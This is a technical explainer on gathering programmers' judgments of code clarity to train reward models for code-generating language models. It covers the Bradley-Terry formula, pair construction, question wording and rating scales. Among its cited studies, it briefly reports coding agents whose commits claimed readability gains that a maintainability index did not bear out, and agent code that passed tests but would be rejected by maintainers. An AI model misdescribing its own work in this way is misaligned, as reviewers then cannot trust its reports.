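# Collecting programmers' judgments of code clarity to train reward models

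## What a clarity judgment is and how a reward model learns from it

A reward model is a neural network trained to give a language model's outputs numerical scores that reflect what people prefer. Developers of code-writing models can use one to steer a model towards code that programmers find clear. Clarity here means how easily a programmer can read, understand and change a piece of code. To build the reward model, developers first need annotators, who are programmers that record which of two pieces of code is clearer or how clear a single piece is.

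Clarity matters because programmers spend much of their time reading code. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, describes a field study by Xia and colleagues in which 78 professionals at two Chinese companies spent about 58% of their time understanding programs.

Take a small task: count the even numbers in a list. Here are two Python functions that do it, both correct.

```python
# Function A: a loop
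def count_even(numbers):
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            count = count + 1
    return count

# Function B: a list comprehension
def count_even(numbers):
    return len([n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0])
```

A list comprehension is Python's notation for building a list in a single expression. Someone who writes Python every day may well call B clearer, because it is one line long and reads almost like the task description. A first-year student would probably pick A.

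Some evidence supports the student's side. In *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures*, da Costa and da Costa (2026) asked 32 undergraduates to work out the output of short programs while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Two of the tasks compared a loop with a comprehension, and one of those was counting even numbers. The median time was 55% longer with the comprehension, and the students kept looking back at the one dense line. The sample was small and consisted of novices, some of whom said in interviews that comprehensions get easier once you know the syntax, so the result is evidence about these readers at least as much as about the code.

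### Readability, understandability, maintainability

"Clearer" can mean at least three things, and annotators who have different ones in mind will give different answers about the same code.

*Readability* is how easy code is to take in while reading. *Understandability* is how easily a reader can work out what the code does, whether the reader reports this or a test measures it. *Maintainability* is how little effort it takes to change the code correctly later. The international standard on software quality, as reproduced by the software-architecture site arc42, describes maintainable software as software that can be "modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". Under this definition, maintainability depends on who is meant to maintain the code.

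Researchers have not consistently distinguished these terms. Buse and Weimer call readability "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand", a definition quoted in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (2021) that merges readability with understandability. *How do Developers Improve Code Readability?* (2023) reports that Posnett and colleagues separate the two, likening readability to analysing syntax and understandability to analysing meaning, and that Rambally counts ease of modification as part of comprehensibility. Anyone who reuses an old dataset of "readability" scores should check which of these qualities its annotators were judging.

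Wyrich points out that a reader can find code readable and still not understand it, as evidence from both code and ordinary text shows. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) describes an experiment in which Avidan and Feitelson showed programmers six real library functions, either with their original variable names or with the names replaced by a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions, the replacement made no significant difference to the time people needed, and every mistake occurred in the versions with the original names, which looked helpful but misled readers.

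Of the two counting functions, the daily Python user ranks B first on readability, but A ranks first on understandability by the undergraduates' times. The maintainability ranking depends on the next change. If the function must also print a warning for every item that isn't a whole number, A needs a couple of extra lines inside its loop. B's comprehension has no room for a separate warning step, so the natural fix is to rewrite it as a loop. If the caller wants the even numbers instead of the count, B needs only the `len` removed, while A needs a list in place of its counter.

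The same thing happens with professionals and production code. In *To What Extent Cognitive-Driven Development Improves Code Readability?*, Barbosa and de Souza (2022) showed 133 developers ten pairs of Java snippets, each pair showing code before and after one restructuring, and asked which was more readable. In one pair, the original had four `if` statements, three of them nested, and the new version merged their conditions into one. The merged version got 124 votes. One of the nine dissenters explained that separate `if`s are easier to debug, which is reasonable but more about maintenance than reading.

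### Why tests can't supply the signal

Functions A and B return the same count for any list of whole numbers. A test suite compares outputs with expected outputs, so both functions pass, no matter how many tests are added. Tests check what ISO (2023), the international standards body, calls functional correctness, which concerns the accuracy of results, not how the code looks to the next programmer.

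According to *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), test execution is still the dominant source of rewards in post-training for code, the stage that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. The paper also criticizes tests because they only work on code that runs by itself, while most real code depends on other packages.

*From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) points out that metrics computed from code alone often miss how far readability depends on the reader and the context. McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, a classic example, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. Both counting functions contain one loop and one condition, so a tool that counts those inside the comprehension gives the two functions the same score. A line count would favour B for every reader, including the students who found comprehensions slower.

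The remaining option is to ask people. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models from human feedback, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, and gives "Which explanation is clearer?" as one example. Judging also takes less skill than writing, so people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one.

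### From a label to a trained code model

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the usual method for code, in which developers collect preference pairs, train a reward model on them, and use its scores to train the code model.

A preference pair is two pieces of code for the same task, plus a label for the one the annotator preferred. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, built 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differ in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. Three experts judged each pair on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). In one pair, both solutions compute Fibonacci numbers, the first with few comments and the second with a comment at almost every step. One expert answered 5 and the other two answered 1.

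A reward model usually learns only which version was preferred from those three answers. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers who collect graded answers commonly reduce them to a binary signal before training. By majority vote, the sparsely commented version becomes "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the one strong opinion is lost. Soft labels, which record the split as a number between 0 and 1, keep more of this information. "Chosen" also means only "better than the alternative on screen", so both programs may be unclear or both perfectly clear.

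The reward model is normally a language model with an extra layer. It takes in the task and one program, and the extra layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number, the score. Annotators compare programs two at a time, but the finished model can score a single program without a comparison, which makes it usable in training.

In the last step, the code model writes programs for a large collection of tasks, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the code model so that high-scoring programs become more likely. In a simpler variant, rejection sampling, the code model writes several programs per task and is then trained further on the best-scoring ones. Both methods still need a separate check for correctness, because a tidy function that returns the wrong count could score very well on clarity.

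### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from comparisons to scores, developers need a rule that links the two. Nearly all of them use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The derivation here follows Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course. Give each item a positive strength $p$, and let the probability that a judge prefers A to B be A's share of the combined strength, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. A neural network outputs numbers that may be negative, so write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

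$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B)$$

If the loop scores 2.0 and the comprehension 1.0, the formula predicts that a judge picks the loop about 73% of the time. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 give the same 73%, and equal scores give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 2.0 by itself doesn't show whether a program is clear enough.

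Solving the formula for the gap that reproduces a given split gives the logarithm of the ratio of votes. For three of the pairs from Barbosa and de Souza, the gaps are as follows.

| Pair | Votes | Share for the winner | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error handling left in place, or moved to its own method | 67 to 66 | 50% | 0.02 |
| Short conditional expression, or a chain of function calls | 95 to 38 | 71% | 0.92 |
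| Merged condition, or nested `if`s | 124 to 9 | 93% | 2.62 |

A real reward model has to find such gaps by training, usually with only a label or a few per pair. For each pair the training procedure computes a loss, a number that it tries to make small:

$$L = -\log \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. Suppose the model scores the loop 1 point above the comprehension. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the loop and 1.31 if the annotator chose the comprehension. At a gap of 0, it would be 0.69 either way. Each label pushes the gap in favor of the chosen version, with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to that label. In this example, a label for the loop widens the gap with strength 0.27, and a label for the comprehension narrows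 it with strength 0.73.

If 100 annotators judge the pair and 73 choose the loop, the score gap settles at 1, where the 73 weak pushes to widen it cancel the 27 strong pushes to narrow it. In this way, many yes-or-no choices produce a graded scale. A single label has no opposing label to balance it, so the loss on that pair keeps shrinking as the gap grows. Developers typically train on the data for only one pass, which limits overfitting to individual labels.

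### What the formula takes for granted

The formula has one score per program and no term for who is judging. Suppose half the annotators are novices, 80% of whom prefer the loop, and half are experts, 80% of whom prefer the comprehension. The pooled vote is 50-50, so the fitted gap between the two scores is 0, the same as if no annotator had a preference.

It also requires choices to be transitive. If program A beats B with a gap of 1, and B beats C with a gap of 1, then A must have a gap of 2 over C and beat it 88% of the time. But an annotator might prefer A to B for its names, B to C for its structure, and C to A because it is shorter. No set of scores can represent this cycle, so the best training can do is give all three programs the same score.

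The formula doesn't allow for ties, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Designers of annotation tools differ on whether to offer "equally clear" as an option. Mokhova and colleagues left it out because people tend to choose it.

Lambert argues that human preferences fit the theory behind a single score poorly, because they drift during labelling, depend on framing, and combine many qualities into one number. On this view, Bradley-Terry is "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". That seems right for clarity too. The shared scale looks like the weakest of the three assumptions, because the judgment of even a five-line function depends so much on who is reading.

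### How an error in the labels becomes a habit

Random mistakes in the labels do limited damage. If the two programs appear on screen in random order, an annotator who clicks without reading is equally likely to favour either one, so such labels shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores without reversing them. Consistent errors are worse, because the code model is then trained to raise its scores and can learn to write the kind of code that annotators wrongly favoured.

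The usual objective for that optimisation is

$$J = \text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}$$

where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the code model has moved from its starting point and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Suppose the annotators are mostly experienced Python users who pick comprehensions over equivalent loops 73% of the time out of sheer familiarity. The reward model learns a bonus of about 1 for comprehensions. Suppose also that the code model used to write each form half the time. The behaviour that maximises $J$ multiplies the odds of a comprehension by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 1, the code model ends up writing comprehensions 73% of the time, the same as the annotators' lean. With $\beta$ at 0.5 it is 88%, and at 0.1 it is above 99.9%.

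A mild preference among the annotators can therefore become something the code model does almost every time, and because the reward rises throughout, this looks like success to the developer. Lambert lists wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that pass from preference labels into finished models, and in code a preference for comments is an obvious candidate. If the people who later maintain the code resemble the undergraduates in the eye-tracking experiment, they will be slower on the programs that the reward model scored highest.

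## Choosing the code that programmers will compare

Annotators' habits and the choice of pairs both cause consistent errors in the labels. When programmers prefer one version of the code, the reward model can learn to associate that preference with any difference between the two versions, including their length or who wrote them.

### Where the two versions come from

The cheapest method is to ask one code model for several solutions to a task and pair two of them. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) drew eight solutions per task from DeepSeek V2 and kept the two whose texts differed most. Both solutions come from the same model, so a difference between models can't explain the label, but they also share that model's habits. If all eight samples have a comment on every line, no pair includes code with fewer comments, so the labels can't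 discourage the habit.

Pairing the outputs of two different models gives more variety. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models along with the running results, and vote. In one example, both models write a photo gallery website. The source code looks equally reasonable in both, but one produces a much better page, so a vote on that pair is mostly about the page. Users could also vote separately on maintainability, and those optional votes are the closest to judgments of clarity.

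A third method pairs existing code with a machine rewrite. For their pairs on commenting, Mokhova and colleagues had the model CodeGemma-7B write heavily commented versions of sparsely commented snippets. Because the model wrote every heavily commented version, a reward model could learn to recognise machine style instead of commenting. Mokhova and colleagues reviewed the rewrites by hand to remove traces of that style. The correctness pairs in Liu and colleagues' benchmark have the same problem, because a human wrote every correct version and a model wrote every wrong one. Having one model rewrite both versions would remove the difference in authorship.

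Programmers can compare code from before and after a refactoring, which changes the code's structure but keeps its behaviour. The advantage of these pairs is that a developer thought the change worth making. However, commits often do several things at once. Paul and colleagues observe that improvements in qualities like readability frequently coincide with changes to what the code does, and they used language models to filter out commits with more than one purpose.

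The later version isn't reliably the clearer one either. In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) examined 403 commits in which coding agents said they were improving readability or clarity. The Maintainability Index, a formula based on size and complexity, fell in 56.1% of them. The index is a weak measure of clarity, so this doesn't prove that the code got worse, but the commit messages are also weak evidence that it got better. A maintainer's approval adds little evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards. It is safer to show annotators both versions in random order, without saying which is newer, and let them decide which is clearer.

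The last method is a controlled edit, which changes one property of a program and leaves the rest alone. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) took 200 classes from eight well-maintained projects and applied 13 edits meant to make code harder to read, such as removing comments, shortening names and inserting branches that never run. They applied each edit separately to the original class, so any difference in judgment between the two versions comes from that edit. However, few programmers would write some of the edited code.

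### One function, three pairs

Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, turned a function that reverses the words in a string into three pairs, which differ in comments, naming and structure. The same recipe works on this function, which adds up unpaid invoices that are past their due date:

```python
def overdue_total(invoices, today):
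    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        if not invoice.paid:
            if invoice.due < today:
                total += invoice.amount
    return total
```

The first pair sets it against a version with different variable names:

```python
def overdue_total(xs, d):
    t = 0
    for x in xs:
        if not x.paid:
            if x.due < d:
                t += x.amount
    return t
```

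The function keeps its name because the tests call it, and `paid`, `due` and `amount` keep theirs because they belong to the invoice class. A label for the original trains the reward model to favor descriptive names over single letters. Nearly every annotator would give that label, so a few such pairs are enough. Changing `invoice` to `inv` instead would show how much abbreviation programmers accept. Changing `total` to `paid_total` would test the kind of misleading name that led readers to make mistakes in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment.

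The second pair changes only the structure:

```python
def overdue_total(invoices, today):
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        if invoice.paid or invoice.due >= today:
            continue
        total += invoice.amount
    return total
```

Both versions have seven lines and use the same names, so neither length nor naming can explain a preference between them. A label favoring this version trains the reward model to prefer skipping irrelevant cases early over nesting, at least with two conditions in a short loop. I expect annotators to disagree, because the new condition describes the invoices to ignore, and the reader has to negate it to see which ones the loop uses.

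The third pair adds one comment and changes nothing else:

```python
def overdue_total(invoices, today):
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        if not invoice.paid:
            # An invoice due today is not late yet
            if invoice.due < today:
                total += invoice.amount
    return total
```

The comment shows that the author chose `<` over `<=` on purpose. A label favoring this version should train the reward model to value such comments, but the model could just as easily learn that more comments are better. To help the model distinguish the two, the dataset also needs a comparison between the same comment-free version and one with a useless comment, such as "add the amount to the total".

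None of the three pairs directly shows whether a programmer would accept poor names to avoid nesting. Comparing the pairs' score gaps answers this only if the effects of naming and nesting are additive. A fourth pair, comparing nested code with good names to code with poor names and an early skip, would test that assumption.

### Both versions have to work

Both versions should pass the same tests before anyone judges their clarity. For example, Gao and colleagues include a wrong solution to their word-reversal task, `s[::-1]`, which reverses the letters, so "hello world" becomes "dlrow olleh" instead of "world hello". The correct version takes three lines. An annotator who notices the mistake will probably pick the longer version because it is correct, even if it isn't clearer. An annotator who misses the mistake may pick the shorter version, and the reward model would then be trained to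 prefer incorrect code.

Labels like these can add up to a preference that no annotator holds. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of a compact and a longer version, and find the two styles equally clear. In 20 pairs the compact version has a bug that everyone spots, so they choose the longer one. If they split evenly on the other 80, the compact version wins 40 of the 100 comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives compact code a penalty of 0.41.

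Annotators can't reliably filter out buggy code by reading it. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) reuses an experiment in which students and professionals read Java methods and then answered three questions about each. In 227 of 440 cases, the participant reported understanding the method but got at least one answer wrong.

Running the code is more dependable, but the results need careful interpretation. When Mokhova and colleagues compared the output of their rewritten snippets with that of the originals, about 14% didn't match. They traced the mismatches to randomly generated test values and small formatting differences, and kept all the pairs. Using the same random values for both versions would have avoided some of these false alarms.

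Tests also let some bugs through. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of software projects reviewed agent-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, and would have rejected roughly half of them. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many of the rejections were due to basic functional errors. Annotators therefore need a way to report suspected bugs separately from their clarity votes.

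The opposite mistake is to throw out good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from pull requests (proposed changes to a project) can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. A filter based on such tests could drop a valid restructuring just because it divides the work differently.

### How different the versions should be

Programmers tend to agree on a pair with an obvious winner, but the model learns little from it, because a label it already expects barely changes its scores. Once the model predicts with 99% probability that programmers will prefer the version with descriptive names, another label favoring that version produces a gradient of only 0.01 on the difference between the two scores.

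When two versions differ very little in clarity, the label is mostly chance. If 55% of programmers prefer one version, the majority of three randomly chosen annotators will favour it only 57% of the time. This rises to 84% of the time if 75% of programmers prefer it, and 99% if 95% do. Close pairs still have some value, because many of them together can train the model to predict a gap near zero, but this takes a lot of labels.

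Wang and Barr's results suggest that deliberately spoiled code is mostly easy to tell from the original. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model that they asked for readability scores, gave the spoiled version a lower score in 95.5% of the Java cases and 92.7% of the Python ones. On unmodified programs that people had rated, the correlation between its ranking and theirs averaged 0.537, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On one dataset it was just 0.206. The percentages and correlations aren't directly comparable, but Wang and Barr also conclude that garbled names and injected code make the worse version obvious, while ordinary programs differ in subtler ways.

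Deliberately making code less readable can also have less effect than expected. In *Java Code Readability Merged & Modified*, Krodinger collected methods from projects known for high code quality and altered some to be less readable. In a survey, the untouched methods averaged 3.68 out of 5 and the altered ones 3.26. The dataset nevertheless gives each of its 69,276 snippets one of these two averages as its score. With averages this close, some altered methods may well be clearer than untouched ones.

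Building pairs from old ratings can hide how small the difference between two snippets is. De Silva and colleagues paired 100 rated snippets with one another. Individual raters had given both snippets the same score in 27.1% of the pairs, but after averaging over 121 raters, only 1.4% were ties. Averaging turned many near-ties into wins, although requiring a minimum difference for a win can restore them. The snippets also do different jobs, so the one with the easier job may win regardless of how well each is written.

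A small pilot can show how strongly annotators agree on each kind of edit. Most of the budget can then go to the kinds where a clear majority, but not everyone, prefers the same version. Choosing by kind of edit is better than deleting individual contested pairs afterwards, because deleting them would overstate how much programmers agree.

### Selecting pairs with a readability formula

Programmers may not see a difference in clarity between two solutions that score differently on a readability formula. Mokhova and colleagues used a formula to select contrasting versions for their 442 readability pairs. They fitted it to existing readability measures, using features such as line length and the numbers of comments and loops. A statistical test then confirmed that the two sides differed, but it used the same formula, so it couldn't show that programmers would see the difference.

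Their purpose was to study preferences, and annotators were free to prefer the low scorer. The circularity becomes a problem when someone treats agreement on such pairs as proof that the formula measures clarity. The selection leaves out pairs that the formula scores equally, even if programmers would see a large difference. Qualities that the formula doesn't measure, such as whether a name is misleading, vary only by chance. A reward model trained on these pairs may just reproduce the formula's scores at greater expense.

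The formula can also rate unclear code as readable. Wang and Barr show a compact program that finds the day of the week using a table of month offsets hidden inside a string. All five developers who rated it gave it 1 out of 5, yet four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles. Anyone using one of those models to select code would have classed the program as readable.

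Formulas are still useful for choosing a varied sample. A dataset builder can draw some pairs with very different scores, some with equal scores, and some that two formulas rank differently. The annotators then decide which version is clearer without seeing the scores.

### Snippets, files and repository changes

Much of the older evidence comes from very short code. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) describes Buse and Weimer's snippets as three consecutive simple statements plus surrounding material such as comments. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) reports that the 100 snippets total 769 lines, an average of fewer than eight each. According to De Silva and colleagues, Buse and Weimer deliberately removed context and algorithmic complexity to focus on low-level readability. Labels on such code provide information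 about names and layout, but little about the design of a program.

With a whole function, annotators can also judge the nesting and whether the comments match the code. But someone who sees only `overdue_total` can't know whether the project already has a function that does the same thing, whether the rest of the code uses "bill" where this function uses "invoice", or whether the check for lateness belongs in the invoice class, where other functions could use it. These questions matter a great deal for maintainability. The maintainers in METR's study could answer them, and they rejected some code for failing to follow project standards.

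*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) uses an automated judge to score whole changes. The judge is given a description of the repository and scores clarity, design and fit with the repository separately from 0 to 2, ignoring whether the change works. Human annotators could give the same three scores. If the full repository is too much to read, showing them the rest of the file, the places that call the function and the project's style rules would provide some of the missing context.

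The pairs should also resemble the code that the reward model will score. Coding agents now change whole repositories, while the commits that Paul and colleagues used for training each touch a single file and date from before March 2019. Agents also make different kinds of changes than humans do. Horikawa and colleagues found that 42.4% of the agents' readability commits dealt with long or complex logic, compared with 18.2% in an earlier study of human developers. Fewer of the agents' commits addressed poor names (14.3%, compared with 20.3% of the human changes). A dataset of human refactorings could therefore have too many renamings and too few restructurings for judging agents' code.

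The most direct remedy is to sample pairs from the code model that developers intend to train, on the kind of repository task it will face. Controlled edits can then add alternatives that the model never produces. Training changes how the model writes, so developers will need new pairs as training continues.

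## Wording the question and choosing the answer scale

Once the pairs are ready, the dataset builder has to decide what to ask about them and what answers annotators can give. Both choices affect the labels, so judgments from the same programmers about the same code can produce quite different reward models.

### What each wording measures

Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, reviewed 95 experiments in which people had to understand code, and observed that researchers often define understanding only by how they measure it. In a preference dataset, the wording of the question defines clarity in the same way.

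The version of `overdue_total` with the variables `xs`, `d` and `t` has less text on each line, so some annotators might call it easier to read than the original, but hardly anyone would say that its purpose is clearer. Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020) use one-character names as their example of this difference in *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, and they asked annotators about the two qualities separately. Their 70 professionals agreed or disagreed with five statements about each Java class. "This code is easy to read" covered readability, and "The semantic meaning of this code is clear" covered understandability. Two more concerned complexity and whether to split the class up, and the last was "Overall, this code is maintainable".

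Answers on understandability had the strongest correlation with those on overall maintainability, at 0.80, and answers on readability had the weakest, at 0.72. Understandability therefore accounts for 64% of the variation in the maintainability answers (the correlation squared), and readability for about half. The true overlap may be smaller, because each person answered all five questions on one screen, and people tend to keep such answers consistent.

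Annotators asked "Which is clearer?" must decide for themselves whether that means readability, understandability or maintainability. "Which would you rather maintain?" directs their attention to future changes, but their answers are predictions, since they don't change the code, and two annotators may have different changes in mind. They may also answer based on their own habits, even though someone else may end up maintaining the code. "Which would you use?" is the least suitable of the three. A programmer can call a function for years without reading its body, so speed, features and trust that it works may matter more than clarity.

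A more specific question could name the reader and the change they have to make. For `overdue_total`, the question might be, "A colleague who knows Python but not this project has to leave disputed invoices out of the total. In which version would that be easier to do correctly?" Annotators are then more likely to imagine the same situation. But each label covers only one kind of change, so the dataset needs many kinds.

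Another option is to define clarity in the instructions. Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, didn't do this because they wanted people's intuitive judgments. They acknowledge that a precise definition, such as a list of factors to consider, might have produced much greater agreement. But if the instructions say that clear code has short functions, annotators will agree that short functions are clear, and the reward model will learn the instructions instead of the programmers' judgment.

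When a survey asks about many specific qualities, annotators may not understand all of them. Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, had ten Java developers from one company rate 30 AI-generated snippets on 13 five-point scales. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.78 for overall readability and 0.67 for naming. It was −0.03, meaning no agreement, for the balance between blocks of colour on the screen, and informal feedback suggested that the developers hadn't understood that scale. A pilot with a few annotators would probably have caught this.

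A scale for explanation ran from too little to too much, so the best score was in the middle. Turning those ratings into preference pairs by treating the higher number as clearer would train the reward model to prefer too much explanation.

### Why "better" is too broad

Suppose one version of `overdue_total` checks that each invoice has a due date before comparing that date with today's. If every invoice in the tests has a due date, both versions pass. An annotator asked to pick the better version may choose the one with the check, because it won't crash when a date is missing, but still find the other one clearer.

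Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this can distort the labels enough to reverse the majority choice. Suppose the plain version leads by 1 point on clarity, but the extra check in the other version is worth 2 points for safety. If annotators judge only clarity, 73% choose the plain version. If they judge which version is better overall, the one with the check leads by 1 point, and only 27% choose the plain version. A reward model trained on the second set of labels gives the clearer code the lower score.

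Developers who train a code model with tests already have a signal for correctness. Asking annotators which version is "better" adds a second correctness signal, based on what they believe after reading the code, and De Silva and colleagues' data show how often such beliefs are wrong. It is better to tell annotators that both versions pass the same tests and ask only about clarity. Developers who also want an overall preference can ask for it separately.

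### Strict and lenient raters

The simplest format is a rating, in which the annotator gives a number to one piece of code. Ratings are quick to collect, and unlike comparisons, they can show that two versions are both bad. But annotators use the numbers differently. Here a strict and a lenient annotator rate three versions of `overdue_total` from 1 (very unclear) to 5 (very clear).

| Version | Strict | Lenient | Strict, minus own average | Lenient, minus own average |
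|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early skip, descriptive names | 3 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| Nested, descriptive names | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Nested, single-letter names | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

One annotator rates the nested version with descriptive names as unclear, below the neutral 3, and the other rates it as clear, above 3. But both put the three versions in the same order. To turn the ratings into pairs, the dataset builder compares only scores from the same annotator. The strict annotator's 3, 2 and 1 become three labels: early skip over nesting, early skip over single letters, and descriptive names over single letters. The lenient annotator's scores produce the same three labels.

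Comparing scores from different annotators can reverse a label. If the strict annotator had rated only the early skip and the lenient one had rated only the nested version with good names, the nested version would have scored higher, 4 to 3, even though both annotators prefer the early skip.

Subtracting each annotator's average, as in the last two columns, also removes the offset, but only if everyone rated a similar mix of code. If an annotator happened to receive only well-written programs, the subtraction would turn their high scores into average ones. Pairs from a single annotator don't depend on this assumption.

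An annotator who rates $n$ programs produces up to $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, or 190 for 20 programs. One careless click affects 19 of these comparisons, so they aren't independent. Most of them also pair programs written for different tasks, which gives little information about how to write either one.

Comparing scores from the same annotator doesn't remove drift, which is a change in a person's standards during the session. Someone who becomes one point stricter over an hour might give one version a 4 at the start and an equally clear version a 3 at the end, so the first would be wrongly labeled as clearer. Showing the versions of a task close together in the session reduces the problem, and showing them side by side nearly eliminates it.

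Buse and Weimer's data are consistent with this. They compared each annotator with the whole group. Cohen's kappa, which counts only identical scores as agreement and corrects for chance, averaged 0.18. Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the snippets, averaged 0.55. Part of the difference arises because kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. A version that counts close scores as partial agreement averaged 0.33, still well below the correlation, although the two measures have different scales. Buse and Weimer argue that the order matters more than the raw scores because they gave annotators no precise guidance on what each number meant.

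### Four sets of ratings

Much of the research on predicting clarity relies on four datasets. Buse and Weimer collected the oldest from computer science students. Dorn, in *A General Software Readability Model*, recruited far more people through an online course and a programming forum, and added Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2017), in *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability*, chose complete methods because many of the earlier snippets started or ended partway through one. Schnappinger and colleagues had professionals judge whole classes.

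| Dataset | Code | Raters | Scale | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buse and Weimer | 100 Java snippets, 7.7 lines on average | 120 students | 1 to 5 | Average correlation with the mean score: 0.55 |
| Dorn | 360 snippets of about 10, 30 or 50 lines | 5,468 people, up to 20 snippets each | 1 to 5 | Average correlation with the mean score: 0.51 |
| Scalabrino and colleagues | 200 Java methods of 10 to 50 lines | 9 students | 1 to 5 | Cronbach's alpha: 0.98 |
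| Schnappinger and colleagues | 519 Java classes | 70 professionals, at least 3 per class | 4 points, on 5 statements | Two raters differed on at least one statement in 73% of cases |

The last column mixes measures that aren't comparable. Scalabrino and colleagues describe their alpha of 0.98 as comparable to the 0.96 for Buse and Weimer's data. But Cronbach's alpha measures how reliable the average of all the raters is, and it rises with the number of raters. If everyone's scores are equally spread out, then

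$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

where $k$ is the number of raters and $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between two of them. With 120 raters, an average correlation of just 0.17 is enough for an alpha of 0.96. Nine raters need 0.84 to reach 0.98. That is remarkably high for judgments of readability, and 21 of the 30 students whom Scalabrino and colleagues invited didn't finish. Anyone who plans to rely on this figure should recompute the agreement from the individual scores.

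Scores don't transfer between datasets. To train models that classify code as readable or unreadable, Buse and Weimer set the cutoff at an average score of 3.14, where their scores had a natural gap, while Scalabrino and colleagues used their dataset's mean, 3.6. A method with an average score of 3.4 would therefore count as readable in the first dataset and unreadable in the second.

Schnappinger and colleagues' scale has only four points, and after combining the raters' answers, they gave 276 of the 519 classes the best label for overall maintainability. So 37% of all possible pairs of classes are ties, which can't show which class is easier to maintain. The dataset is still valuable because professional judgments of whole classes are rare, and *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) uses it as a benchmark. But like the other three datasets, it can't replace comparisons of two solutions to the same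 task.

### Forced choices, ties and grades

A direct comparison avoids the problem of some annotators being stricter than others, because each annotator judges both versions by the same standard. In a forced choice, the annotator must pick one of the two, and the label records which one they preferred but not how strongly. A faint preference for the early skip therefore counts as much as a strong dislike of single-letter names.

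The split of votes among many annotators doesn't fully make up for this, because it measures how many people prefer a version, not how much they prefer it. If all 100 annotators find one version only slightly clearer, the vote is 100 to 0, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats this as an enormous gap in clarity.

Leaving out the middle option can also change the result. Suppose 36 of 100 annotators find a commented version clearer, 24 prefer the version without comments, and 40 see no difference. Among those with a preference, the commented version wins 60% of the votes, a score gap of 0.41. If the other 40 have to choose and do so at random, its share falls to 56% and the gap to 0.24, which is harmless. But they may fall back on a habit, such as picking the shorter version. If all 40 do this, the commented version loses 36 to 64, the gap becomes −0.58, and the reward model learns the habit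 of people who saw no difference in clarity.

A tie option prevents this, but annotators may overuse it. Schnappinger and colleagues left the neutral point off their rating scale so that experts would show at least a tendency. A dataset builder who offers ties should separate "equally clear", which is information about the code, from "I can't judge this code", which means the pair needs a different annotator.

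Graded preferences record some information about how much clearer one piece of code is than another. Mokhova and colleagues use a six-point scale with no middle option, and Nvidia's general-purpose dataset HelpSteer3-Preference also records how much better one answer is. One person's "much clearer" may be another's "slightly clearer", so the strength still varies with the annotator, although the direction doesn't. Schnappinger and colleagues argue that a scale with weak and strong answers makes a separate question about confidence unnecessary. That seems doubtful, because a programmer can be certain that a difference is small. For most clarity datasets, a five-point scale looks like the best compromise, with "much clearer" and "slightly clearer" on each side and "no real difference" in the middle. If some annotators choose the middle far more often than others on the same pairs, the dataset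 builder can look into why.

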